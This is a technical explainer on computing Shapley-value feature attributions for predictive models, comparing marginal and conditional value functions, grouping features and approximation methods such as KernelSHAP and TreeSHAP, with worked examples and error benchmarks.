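Calculating marginal values means running the model on combinations of features that may be rare or impossible. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In the worked example, half of the background cases have a negative x2, and the marginal calculation pairs them all with x1 = 2. In the data, only about 0.4% of cases with x1 = 2 have a negative x2.

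This does no harm when the model is f = x1, but a flexible model can behave arbitrarily where it had no training data. Miroshnikov and colleagues construct an extreme case, which also works with two binary features. Suppose the two features always agree in the data, with both at 1 in half of the cases and both at 0 in the rest. A model outputs 1 if the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. Its output is therefore 0 for every case in the data. But when both features equal 1, their marginal contributions are +0.25 and −0.25, because the second feature is 0 in half of the background cases.

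These contributions describe the function accurately, but only for inputs that never occur in real cases. The conditional value function assigns both features a contribution of zero.

### The costs of conditional values

When an explanation credits unused features, the shares depend on which features the analyst puts in the table. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using the age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference of 25,535 people in a health survey. The model did not use body mass index, but when they added it to the conditional explanation, it received credit and the relative importance of the other features fell. Likewise, deleting x2 from the worked example raises the share of x1 from 60% to 100%.

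The other drawback of conditional values is that they must be estimated. Olsen and Christensen compared estimation methods on five real data sets, scoring each by the average squared gap between the full prediction and the estimated v(S). Lower scores are better, though even the exact conditional value function would not usually score zero. In measurements of abalone, a shellfish, the seven features had an average correlation of 0.89. A method that assumed the features were independent, and so in effect used marginal values, scored 8.679. Regression with TabPFN, a model pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, scored about 1.135.

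The gap was much smaller in diabetes data with an average correlation of 0.35, where the scores were 0.196 and 0.125. Marginal values are therefore poor substitutes for conditional ones when features are strongly dependent.

Methods that make stronger assumptions about how the features are distributed are more accurate only if those assumptions hold. In Olsen and Christensen's simulations, methods that assumed a normal distribution were the most accurate when the features were normally distributed, but they became notably less accurate when the distribution changed. Some methods can also take too long to be practical. On a data set with 14 features, and thus 16,384 coalitions, regression with TabPFN took three days, while a tree-based alternative took 35 days on different hardware.

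Grouping reduces this work. Treating 14 features separately requires 16,382 conditional estimates, while using four groups requires only 14. These counts exclude the empty and full coalitions, whose values need no estimation.

### When groups are independent

Sarpong and Commey state that marginal and conditional values agree only when all the features are mutually independent. For groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional Shapley values agree whenever the groups are independent of one another, however strongly the features within each group depend on each other.

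If the groups are independent, knowing the values of the present groups does not change the distribution of the absent ones. Conditional and marginal draws therefore come from the same distribution and give the same v(S) for each coalition S of whole groups. This holds for any model, including one with interactions between groups.

In the worked example, x1 and x2 are strongly dependent. Grouping them gives the group all 2 points under either value function. The results still differ within the group, where an Owen value would divide the points as 2 and 0 under one value function and as 1.2 and 0.8 under the other.

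Unlike group Shapley values, summed Shapley values can differ between the marginal and conditional value functions even when the groups are independent. Miroshnikov and colleagues show this with the model f = x2·x3, where x1 and x2 form one group and x3 forms another, independent group. Suppose all three features are standard normal, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, and every feature equals 2, so the prediction is 4. The group Shapley values are 2 and 2 under both value functions. The summed values are also 2 and 2 under the marginal version, but about 1.47 and 2.53 under the conditional one. They differ because some coalitions include x1 without x2, and the conditional version then uses x1 to help predict x2, even though the model ignores x1. The summed values do agree under both versions when the model is additive across the independent groups.

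### Similar predictions, different explanations

Another problem with marginal values is that, when features are dependent, they can differ between models that make nearly identical predictions. Suppose x1 and x2 are almost exact copies, so the models x1 + x2 + x3 and 2x1 + x3 predict nearly the same values. If every feature has an average of 0 and a case has x1 = x2 = 2, the marginal contributions of x1 and x2 are 2 and 2 in the first model but 4 and 0 in the second. Their conditional contributions are close to 2 and 2 in both models. Treated as a group, x1 and x2 contribute 4 in either model.

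Miroshnikov and colleagues generalize this example. They measure the distance between two models, or between two explanations, as the root mean square difference between their values over the data. They prove that the distance between a feature's conditional Shapley values under two models never exceeds the distance between the models. Marginal values have no such limit when the dependence between features is strong enough, so a bank that retrains its model could report very different marginal values even though its predictions hardly change. Grouping features restores the limit if the groups are independent, because marginal and conditional group values are then equal.

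Their first experiment used simulated data in which x1 and x2 were noisy functions of the same hidden variable. The outcome was 3·x2·x3 plus noise, with x3 independent of x1 and x2. They trained two models on the same 25,000 cases using different versions of gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees. The distance between their predictions was only 0.09, against a typical prediction size of 1.37, but one model made almost no use of x1 while the other relied on it heavily.

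The distances between the two models' marginal explanations were 0.181 for x1 and 0.186 for x2, about twice the distance between the models. When x1 and x2 formed one group, the distance for that group was only 0.052. For x3, which was independent from the start, the distance stayed at about 0.05.

The second experiment kept the training method fixed and varied the noise in x1 and x2. With less noise, either feature was a better substitute for the other. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained five models and compared each with the true function on a common set of cases. The table gives the distance between each model's predictions and those of the true function, then the distances between their marginal explanations.

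| Noise setting | Predictions | x1 alone | x2 alone | x1 and x2 as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

All five models predicted about equally well. Without noise, however, the error in the explanations of x1 and x2 was about ten times the error in the predictions, both measured against the true function. The group's explanation stayed close to the true function's in every row.

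The result was milder on real data. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two models to predict credit card default from 20 features, using 27,000 cases. They clustered the features by dependence into 15, 12, 10 and then 6 groups. In each grouping, the two models' explanations were closer together for groups than for single features. With 6 groups, the total distance between the group explanations was about the same as the distance between the models.

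Any grouping would produce part of that improvement, because merging features lets their differences cancel whether or not the features depend on each other. If all 20 features formed one group, for example, its contribution would be the prediction minus the average prediction, so the explanations would differ only as much as the centred predictions do. Comparing the results with those from random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain came from grouping dependent features.

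Grouping also changed the ranking in the credit data. The customer's credit limit contributed more than any one of the six past bill amounts, but less than all six as a group. The single-feature ranking made billing history look less important because it divided billing history's contribution among six similar columns.

### Choosing groups with dependence in mind

These results favour putting strongly dependent features in the same group, as long as readers can still understand what the group means. Gnasso gives similar advice, based on how reliably importance can be estimated. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, 95% confidence intervals contained the true conditional importance in only 73% of simulations for one feature and 68% for the other. More data did not fix the problem. For correlations of about 0.9 or higher, Gnasso recommends either reporting one importance for the whole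 cluster or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

A column computed from other columns is a clear candidate for grouping with them. *RelShap* (2026) gives the example of a linear model in which one feature completely determines a second. If the value function respects that dependency, half of the second feature's marginal contribution moves to the first. If both features are in the same group, this transfer doesn't change the group's total.

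But merging correlated groups can also hide information an auditor needs. If salary and job title form one group, the auditor cannot tell from its share whether the model uses job title at all. Groups should stay separate when the analyst has a separate question about each, even if they are correlated, and the analyst should then compute both the marginal and conditional shares. For a model already in use, the marginal share is the natural one to report first, because it gives no credit to a group the model ignores.

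## Computing group contributions exactly and approximately

The Shapley formula sums over coalitions, so the computation it needs depends mainly on the number of groups. G groups form 2^G coalitions, which is 32 for 5 groups, 1,024 for 10 and about a million for 20. The marginal value function requires running the model once per background row for each coalition. With 1,000 background rows, 5 groups take about 32,000 runs, which many models finish in seconds, and 20 groups take about a billion.

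With few enough groups, the analyst can compute the sum exactly. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) reports exact contributions for 14 factors from 16,384 runs of a climate model. But grouping does not always reduce the number of coalitions enough. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos et al., 2023) gives the example of 200 features in 30 groups, which still form over a billion coalitions.

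### Two sources of error

Evaluating every coalition may still not give exact contributions, because each v(S) can be an estimate. When applicants fall evenly into the eight combinations of loan features, group A's marginal contribution is 4.875. A lender that doesn't know this distribution has to estimate the contribution from a sample of applicants. By linearity, this estimate is the average of A's contributions when each sampled applicant in turn is the single baseline.

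These single-baseline contributions range from 0 to 9, with a standard deviation of 3.18. With 100 background applicants, the lender's estimate is typically off by about 3.18/√100, or 0.32 points, even though it uses all four coalitions. With 10,000 applicants, the typical error falls to 0.03. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove that, in general, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of background rows.

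Sampling the coalitions adds an error separate from the one that comes from sampling background rows. Enlarging one sample doesn't reduce the error from the other.

The background error disappears if the analyst defines the baseline as the average over a particular sample of K rows. The contributions then explain the gap between the prediction and the average output for those rows, and another auditor needs the same rows to reproduce the contributions. A single-baseline value function also has no background error.

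### Sampling orders of the groups

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, the simplest approximation is permutation sampling, which is based on the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orderings of the groups. It has four steps.

1. Draw a random order of the groups.
2. Start with every group absent and add the groups in that order, computing v after each step.
3. Credit each group with the change in v when it joins.
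4. Repeat for M orders and average each group's changes.

Every order starts with the empty coalition and ends with the full one, so each new order requires evaluating only G − 1 further coalitions. The changes within an order add up to the difference in value between the full and empty coalitions, and so do the groups' average changes across orders. The estimates are also unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over repeated runs.

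The number of orders determines how far off they might be. If the changes for a group span a range of at most r, the probability that its estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Mε²/r²). *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* extends this bound to all the groups at once. To keep every error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

M = r²/(2ε²) × ln(2G/δ)

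Suppose there are 20 groups, the changes span at most 12 points, and the analyst wants every contribution to be within half a point of its exact value with 95% confidence. The formula gives 288 × ln(800), or about 1,926 orders. These require evaluating about 37,000 coalitions, compared with about a million for the exact computation. Halving the tolerated error would quadruple the number of orders.

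The range r is rarely known in advance. Because the bound covers the worst case, fewer orders often suffice. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) bounds the players' combined error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. This requires a number of orders that grows slightly faster than the number of players, whereas bounding each player's error separately requires a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of players.

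### Sampling coalitions and background rows together

Permutation sampling still requires computing v(S) at every step, and with marginal values, each v(S) requires running the model once for every background row. An analyst who samples K coalitions and evaluates each on K rows needs about K² model runs per group to get an error proportional to 1/√K.

Kotsiopoulos and colleagues get the same error rate with a number of runs proportional to K. Their method does the following for each group and each background row.

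1. Draw a random coalition of the other groups, by choosing its size uniformly from 0 to G − 1 and then choosing a coalition of that size at random.
2. Run the model with that coalition's features taken from the case being explained and all other features taken from the background row.
3. Run it again with the group's own features also taken from the case being explained.
4. Record the difference between the two outputs.

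The group's estimated contribution is the average of the K differences. Each background row is paired with only one random coalition per group, so the combined error from sampling rows and coalitions shrinks as 1/√K.

In the loan example, the differences for group A have a standard deviation of 3.67. With 100 rows, the typical error is 0.37 points, only slightly more than the 0.32 points from running every coalition on every row. The method isn't worth using with two groups, because it needs four runs per row to estimate both contributions and the full calculation needs three. With 20 groups, it needs 40 runs per row instead of about a million. Because it samples separately for each group, the estimates may not add up exactly to the total.

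An analyst who wants the contributions for one fixed background sample can keep drawing rows from it at random, for more rounds than the sample has rows. More rounds shrink the sampling error towards zero, but they don't reduce the difference between that sample and the wider population.

The same approach works for Owen values. Here the method draws a random set of other groups and then a random subset of the feature's own group. Drawing from all feature coalitions would be inefficient because the Owen formula gives many of them zero weight.

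### Paired sampling

Paired sampling, also called antithetic sampling, evaluates each random order together with its reverse. In the loan example, A gets 3 points in one order and 9 in the other, and the average is exactly its contribution of 6.

According to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021), pairing multiplies the variance of an estimate by 1 plus the correlation between the two results in a pair. Pairing therefore reduces the variance when one result tends to be high where the other is low, which is common but not guaranteed.

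*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if the value function has no interactions beyond pairs of players. Reversing the order credits each pair's interaction to the other player, so each gets half on average. This doesn't hold for three-way interactions. If the three loan features join in the order a1, a2, b and then in reverse, their average contributions are 5, 1 and 6 instead of 4, 3 and 5, because the interaction goes to b in the first order and to a1 in the second, so a2 gets none.

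Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a general explanation for why pairing works. Write S′ for the complement of S, the coalition of all the groups that S leaves out. Any value function is the sum of two parts:

- odd part: [v(S) − v(S′)] / 2
- even part: [v(S) + v(S′)] / 2

The Shapley value depends only on the odd part. The loan groups illustrate this.

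| Groups present | v(S) | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| both | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Applying the Shapley formula to the odd part gives A ½ × (0 + 6) + ½ × (6 − 0) = 6 points, which is its full contribution. Applying it to the even part gives A ½ × (3 − 6) + ½ × (6 − 3) = 0 points.

The even part of any value function contributes nothing to the Shapley values. Suppose coalition S leaves out group i, and T contains every group that is neither in S nor i. In the even part, S has the same value as T with i added, and T has the same value as S with i added. The change when i joins S is therefore the negative of the change when i joins T. Both changes have the same Shapley weight, so they add up to zero. Evaluating a coalition together with its complement lets an estimator remove the even part, which would otherwise only add noise.

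### KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, turns the Shapley calculation into a regression. It looks for contributions φ that make v(∅) plus the contributions of the groups in S as close as possible to v(S). For a coalition of s groups, the squared gap has the weight

w(s) = 1 / [C(G, s) · s · (G − s)]

where C(G, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. A constraint makes the contributions add up to v(all groups) − v(no groups). If the regression includes every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley value.

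For the three loan features, every coalition of one or two features has a weight of 1/6. Adding a1 to the empty coalition raises the score by 2, and removing it from the full coalition lowers the score by 8. The number that best fits both changes is 5. For a2, the changes are 1 and 7, which give 4, and for b they are 3 and 9, which give 6. These three numbers add up to 15, 3 more than the total of 12, so the constraint lowers each by 1. This gives the exact values of 4 for a1, 3 for a2 and 5 for b.

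When there are many groups, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a random sample of coalitions, drawing each one with probability proportional to its weight. Every evaluation of v then helps to estimate all the contributions.

KernelSHAP's sampling rule is a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced it with one based on leverage scores, which measure how much each row (here, each coalition) matters to a regression. They proved that a coalition of s of the G groups has leverage score 1/C(G, s), so their method, Leverage SHAP, can draw a size uniformly from 1 to G − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. With 20 groups, about 30% of KernelSHAP's draws contain either a single group or all but one, compared with about 11% of Leverage SHAP's.

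Leverage SHAP also evaluates the complement of each coalition it draws, and it avoids drawing the same coalition twice. It reweights the sampled rows to correct for their chances of selection, then solves the regression with the contributions constrained to sum to the required total. Avoiding repeats matters when there are few groups, because a method that draws with replacement can still be inaccurate after 2^G evaluations, which are enough to compute the exact answer.

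The guarantee for Leverage SHAP requires on the order of G·log(G/δ) + G/(εδ) evaluations. With probability 1 − δ, the squared error of the fit is then at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The squared errors of the contributions therefore add up to at most ε·γ times the sum of the squared contributions, where γ measures how poorly an additive function fits v. The guarantee weakens as the groups interact more. It also covers only the combined error, so a small group's contribution can still be far off relative to its size. Musco and Witter note that later work has proved guarantees for KernelSHAP as well.

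Pairing can make these regressions more accurate. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that when the sample consists of complementary pairs, the regression splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts. An additive fit therefore gives the same contributions as a fit that also includes every pairwise interaction. However, m evaluations provide only m/2 separate observations of the odd part, which can increase the variance, so pairing isn't certain to help.

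### Surrogate models and their bias

KernelSHAP approximates v with an additive function. Other methods use a more flexible surrogate g, such as a set of decision trees that predicts v(S) from which groups are present. If the Shapley values of g are easy to compute, the analyst can use them to estimate those of v.

The problem is that g may never match v. By linearity,

φ(v) = φ(g) + φ(v − g)

and an uncorrected surrogate leaves out the last term. If g belongs to a class of functions that cannot represent v, that term can persist however many coalitions the analyst evaluates.

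Suppose the surrogate for the loan score is an ordinary additive regression, fitted to all eight feature coalitions with equal weights and no constraint on the total. Its coefficients are 3.5 for a1, 2.5 for a2 and 4.5 for b, each half a point too low. The fit already uses every coalition, so further evaluations can't remove the error. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of function but gets the exact values because of its coalition weights and its constraint on the total.

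*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) presents RegressionMSR, which estimates the missing term and adds it back. The method builds on maximum sample reuse (MSR), which uses every sampled coalition to estimate every group's contribution, with a positive weight if the coalition contains the group and a negative weight if it doesn't. MSR alone is noisy because its variance depends on the size of v. RegressionMSR applies MSR to v − g, so the estimate is noisy only to the extent that the surrogate g fits badly.

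The method works as follows.

1. Sample coalitions, evaluate v on them, and divide them into k parts.
2. For each part, train a surrogate on the other k − 1 parts.
3. Compute the surrogate's exact Shapley values.
4. Correct them with an MSR estimate of φ(v − g) from the part held out of training.
5. Average the k sets of corrected values.

Holding out data makes the result unbiased. In Witter and colleagues' experiments with trees, training and correcting a single surrogate on the same sample was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster. This version still gives exact values once it has used every coalition. With a smaller sample, however, the correction is too small because the trees have already fitted the cases used to measure their errors.

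The version with held-out data also has an error guarantee. If at least k²G/(εδ) coalitions are drawn independently, then with probability 1 − δ the squared errors of the contributions add up to at most ε times a weighted squared error of the worst surrogate. A better surrogate therefore tightens the bound.

Fumagalli and colleagues avoid the bias differently with their method, OddSHAP. It samples pairs of complementary coalitions and trains boosted trees on them, but uses the trees only to find the most important interactions. It then fits a regression on the single players and the selected interactions, with weights and constraints like those of KernelSHAP. This regression gives exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, even if the selected interactions are the wrong ones.

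OddSHAP describes interactions using terms that each correspond to a set of players. A term equals 1 if a coalition contains an even number of the set's players and −1 if it contains an odd number. If the set itself has an odd number of players, its term belongs to the odd part of the value function. Terms for sets with an even number of players don't affect the Shapley values, so OddSHAP ignores them.

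By default, it allows one regression term for every ten sampled coalitions. With fewer than ten coalitions per player, it returns the trees' own Shapley values, which brings back the bias of an uncorrected surrogate. The calculation time grows with the cube of the number of samples, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the sample is large.

Some methods use fewer model evaluations by assuming that complex interactions don't exist. One design in the same study sets all interactions among five or more players to zero. It did well on most of the tree-based models but much worse on the neural networks, where those interactions were not zero. An analyst who doesn't know how strongly the groups interact should prefer a method that converges to the exact values without that assumption.

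### Approximating over a hierarchy of image regions

An image can have tens of thousands of pixels, so methods for images often use Owen values on a hierarchy of regions. *ShapBPT* divides each region into two parts. It averages each part's contribution with the other part absent and with it present, then repeats the calculation inside each part.

After d rounds of splitting, a balanced hierarchy has 2^d regions, and each needs a value in 2^d different contexts. This requires on the order of 4^d evaluations, the square of the number of regions. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* likewise derives a computational complexity between the square and the cube of the number of pixels for balanced hierarchies. This is far below 2^n, but even the square is about 2.5 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

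*ShapBPT* therefore works within a fixed evaluation budget. It repeatedly splits the region with the largest total contribution, using two evaluations per split, and divides the credit equally among the pixels of any region it hasn't split. This concentrates the evaluations where the model seems to respond most. However, a region with one strongly positive half and one strongly negative half can have a total near zero, so the method may never split it.

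The hierarchy also rules out some coalitions. Suppose an image has four quarters, with 1 and 2 forming the top half and 3 and 4 the bottom half. When the method computes the value of quarter 1, the bottom half is either fully present or fully absent. Across all four quarters, the calculation uses 12 of the 16 coalitions. The four it leaves out are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, which combine one quarter from the top with one from the bottom.

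The model's outputs for those four coalitions affect the ordinary Shapley values but not the Owen values. That is fine if the analyst wants Owen values for that particular hierarchy. But if the analyst uses the results in place of ordinary Shapley values, leaving out those outputs introduces an error that more sampling within the same hierarchy won't remove.

### Exact methods for tree models

For some models, the analyst can use the model's structure to avoid summing over coalitions. Interventional TreeSHAP does this for decision trees and sums of trees, using marginal values. With a single background row, the model reaches a leaf only if certain features come from the case being explained and certain others from the background row. Each leaf's part of the Shapley sum then has a simple formula, and the program adds these parts over all leaves, trees and rows.

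Kotsiopoulos and colleagues say its running time is proportional to the number of trees times the maximum number of leaves per tree times the number of background rows. With 100 trees, 16 leaves each and 1,000 rows, that product is 1.6 million. The result is exact for that background sample, but the sample can differ from the population.

TreeSHAP normally returns values for single features. Adding them up gives the summed Shapley value, which can differ from the group value even when every feature's value is exact, because the two scores average over different orders. In the loan example, group A has a summed value of 7 and a group value of 6.

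The analyst can compute exact group values by evaluating all 2^G coalitions of the G groups or by changing the leaf calculation so that each group is one player. In the second approach, a leaf contributes nothing if reaching it requires one feature of a group from the case being explained and another from the background row, because a coalition of whole groups takes all of a group's features from the same row.

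TreeSHAP also has a path-dependent version, which needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training cases that went each way. This is fast, but it computes a different quantity, which depends on how the tree is built as well as on what it predicts.

For example, suppose two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2, agree in 80% of cases and each equals 1 half of the time. One tree splits only on x1 and outputs its value. Another splits on x2 and then on x1 but also outputs the value of x1, so the two trees always make the same predictions. The table shows the path-dependent results when both features equal 1.

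| Tree | v(none) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits on x1 only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Splits on x2, then x1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The share of x2 is 0% for one tree and 30% for the other. In this example, the simpler tree's values match the marginal values and the larger tree's match the conditional values, but in general path-dependent values match neither. An auditor should therefore find out which version produced the tree-based shares before comparing them with others.

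### Exact methods for products

Some models multiply their features' effects. In a Cox survival model, for example, each feature multiplies the patient's relative risk by some factor. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for such models without enumerating the coalitions of features.

In the simplest case, v(S) is the product of a factor u for each player in S, and absent players count as 1. If every player other than i is present with probability t, independently of the rest, the expected product is easy to write down. Averaging over all values of t between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley weights:

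φ(i) = (u_i − 1) × ∫ Π_{j≠i} (1 − t + t·u_j) dt

Suppose one factor doubles the risk and another triples it, so that together they raise the relative risk from 1 to 6. The doubling factor gets 1 × ∫(1 + 2t) dt = 2 points and the tripling factor gets 2 × ∫(1 + t) dt = 3 points, and these add up to the increase of 5.

With d players, the function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, gives the exact integral of such a polynomial from its values at d/2 points, rounded up. In the example, one point is enough because at t = ½ the functions equal 2 and 1.5, which again gives 2 and 3.

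The method needs even fewer points if the analyst accepts a small error, and it calculates in advance how many are enough. For a Cox model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation used 198,033 points and took about five minutes per patient. With a tolerance of one millionth, the calculation needed at most 53 points and took 0.36 seconds.

QuadraSHAP also handles weighted sums of products, which cover marginal values computed with a background sample and several other kinds of model, including tree ensembles. Its error guarantee applies only to the integral, so rounding and the choice of background rows are separate sources of error. The method extends to groups by multiplying the factors of a group's features into a single factor, after which the same formula gives exact group Shapley values.

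The explained output has to be on a scale where the effects multiply, which for logistic regression is the odds. An exact explanation of the odds does not explain the probability, and an exact explanation of the probability is much harder to compute.

### Which cases are tractable

Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) show in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* that, when features are independent, computing Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus that average, so we can find the average from them. Conversely, a feature's Shapley value can be computed from the average output under 2n different input distributions, where n is the number of features. Computing Shapley values is therefore feasible for linear regression and decision trees but not, in general, for the probabilities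 from a logistic regression.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) covers further cases, including data with dependent features. In the table, "polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. "Hard" means the problem is at least NP-hard or hard in a similar sense, so no known polynomial-time method works in every case.

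| Model | Single-baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles with a numerical output | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, hard for the distribution of a data set |
| Tree ensembles that output a class by voting | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The choice of value function can therefore decide whether an exact answer is feasible for the same model, and so can the choice of output. For a tree ensemble that classifies cases, explaining the numerical score before the vote is much easier than explaining the final class. Approximation doesn't always avoid the difficulty. Musco and Witter point out that guaranteeing an error proportional to the Shapley value is also NP-hard.

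These results describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of players in the worst case, so they matter much less when there are only a few groups. With five groups, an auditor can compute exact marginal contributions for a neural network by running it on all 32 coalitions for each row of a fixed background sample.

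## Measuring the error of an approximation

An approximate table of contributions looks just like an exact one, because every group has a number and the numbers usually add up to the right total. To measure the error, an auditor has to run the same approximation on cases with a known exact answer.

### Why a correct total proves nothing

In the loan example, groups A and B each contribute 6 of the 12 points, but in any single order the first group to join gets 3 and the second gets 9. An analyst who uses one random order will therefore estimate A's share as either 25% or 75% instead of the correct 50%, even though the contributions add up to 12 in both cases.

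Permutation sampling always produces estimates that sum to the correct total, and KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP impose that sum as a constraint. With any of these methods, the groups' errors cancel exactly, however large they are, so a correct total is not evidence that the estimates are accurate. When a method estimates each group separately, a gap between the sum and the total reveals an error. Rescaling the estimates to close the gap hides that evidence, and the estimates may still be wrong.

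Averaging over more orders brings A's share closer to 50%. One order gives 25% or 75% with equal probability, which is a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so the average of M independent orders has a standard error of 25/√M. For a 95% margin of 2 percentage points, the analyst needs

1.96 × 25/√M = 2, so M = 24.5² ≈ 600

With 100 orders, the margin is 4.9 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,400 orders. Under the worst-case bound for permutation sampling, a 2-point margin would take about 1,150 orders, because the bound doesn't rely on the normal approximation behind the factor 1.96.

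This sampling is unnecessary here because evaluating each of the four coalitions once gives the exact answer, as does evaluating one order and its reverse. Once both orders have been drawn, the analyst has every value of v, and the remaining error comes only from how often each order was drawn. For example, if A joins first in 324 of 600 orders instead of 300, its estimated share is 48%.

### Comparing an approximation with exact values

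The following procedure measures the error of any approximation.

1. Fix the groups, the output scale, the baseline and the background rows, so that the exact and approximate calculations use the same value function.
2. Compute exact contributions for a set of cases.
3. Run the approximation on each case with many random seeds, using the budget intended for the real analysis.
4. Record each group's error in points and in percentage points of share.
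5. Repeat the test with a larger budget, and then separately with another background sample.

The exact values and the estimates should use the same background rows, because a comparison across different rows mixes two kinds of error. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* uses the same 100 background rows for both. The exact values for those rows can be computed directly, whereas the contributions for the whole population are unavailable in practice.

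Exact values can be computed by evaluating every coalition or by using the special methods for trees and product models. For example, the quadrature method of Mohammadi and colleagues can supply reference values for a product model with far too many features to evaluate every coalition. If the approximation estimates group Shapley values, the reference values must also be computed with whole groups as players.

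Running the method with many seeds separates random error from bias. For each group, the mean squared error across runs equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the estimates. A larger budget usually reduces the variance, but if the average error stays away from zero as the budget grows, the method is probably biased.

A small error in points can become a large error in shares when the total is small. If the total is 12 points, an error of 0.24 points changes a share by 2 percentage points. If three groups contribute +9, −3 and −5 points, the total is only 1 point, and the same error changes a share by 24 percentage points.

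Evaluating more coalitions doesn't reduce the error from the background sample, so that error needs its own test. When applicants fall evenly into the eight combinations of loan features, A's exact marginal share is 59%. Suppose the lender evaluates all four coalitions on 100 randomly chosen applicants. A's contribution and the total both depend on which applicants are in the sample. Under the standard formula for the error of a ratio, the share's typical error is about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,200 applicants.

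### What each error measure hides

Write e(i) for the estimated contribution of group i minus its exact contribution φ(i). Four measures summarize the errors of G groups.

- Mean squared error is Σ e(i)² / G.
- Normalized error is Σ e(i)² / Σ φ(i)².
- Largest coordinate error is the largest absolute value of e(i).
- Rank agreement is the fraction of pairs of groups that the estimates put in the right order.

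Suppose four groups have exact contributions of 9, 2, 0.6 and 0.4 points. The table compares three estimates, each of which adds up to the correct total of 12.

| Estimated contributions | Mean squared error | Normalized error | Largest error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2.5, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.345 | 0.016 | 1.0 | 6 of 6 |
| 9, 2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 5 of 6 |
| 9, 2, 1.2, −0.2 | 0.180 | 0.008 | 0.6 | 6 of 6 |

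The estimate in the top row ranks the groups perfectly but has the largest errors by every other measure. The estimate in the middle row has the smallest errors but puts the last two groups in the wrong order and doubles the fourth group's share, from 3.3% to 6.7%. The estimate in the bottom row also ranks the groups perfectly and has a normalized error under 1%, but its contribution for the fourth group has the wrong sign.

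Mean squared error depends on the units of the output, so it can't be compared across models. Normalized error avoids this problem, but large contributions dominate it, so a wrong sign on a small contribution may barely affect it. It is also a squared quantity, so a normalized error of 0.01 means that the combined error is 10% of the combined size of the contributions, rather than 1%, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

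The largest coordinate error is the only one of the four measures that limits the error of every group, and Mohammadi and colleagues let the user set a tolerance for it. It doesn't show whether one group is that far off or all of them are, or how large the error is relative to a group's contribution. An error of 0.6 points is small for a contribution of 9 points but larger than a contribution of 0.4. Rank agreement depends only on the order of the contributions, so a tiny error can reduce it when two groups are nearly tied.

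Musco and Witter explain that a general method can't use only a few evaluations to guarantee that every estimated contribution is within, say, 10% of its exact value. This is because a value function could be zero for every coalition except one, and the method would have to find that coalition to know whether a contribution is zero.

Averaging over runs can hide large errors in individual runs. When Musco and Witter ran a basic version of KernelSHAP 100 times on a model with four features, the median normalized error was 0.00026, but a minority of bad runs raised the mean to 0.033, more than 100 times the median. An auditor who will run the method once per applicant needs to know about those bad runs, so the report should include a high percentile of the error as well as its average.

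### Benchmarks on estimation error

Musco and Witter compared Leverage SHAP with KernelSHAP on tree models for eight data sets, using TreeSHAP to compute the exact values. The table gives the mean normalized error over 100 runs for four of the data sets, with ten evaluations per feature. "Optimized" KernelSHAP, the version in the widely used SHAP library, samples coalitions in complementary pairs and limits repeats.

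| Data set | Basic KernelSHAP | Optimized KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Leverage SHAP without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
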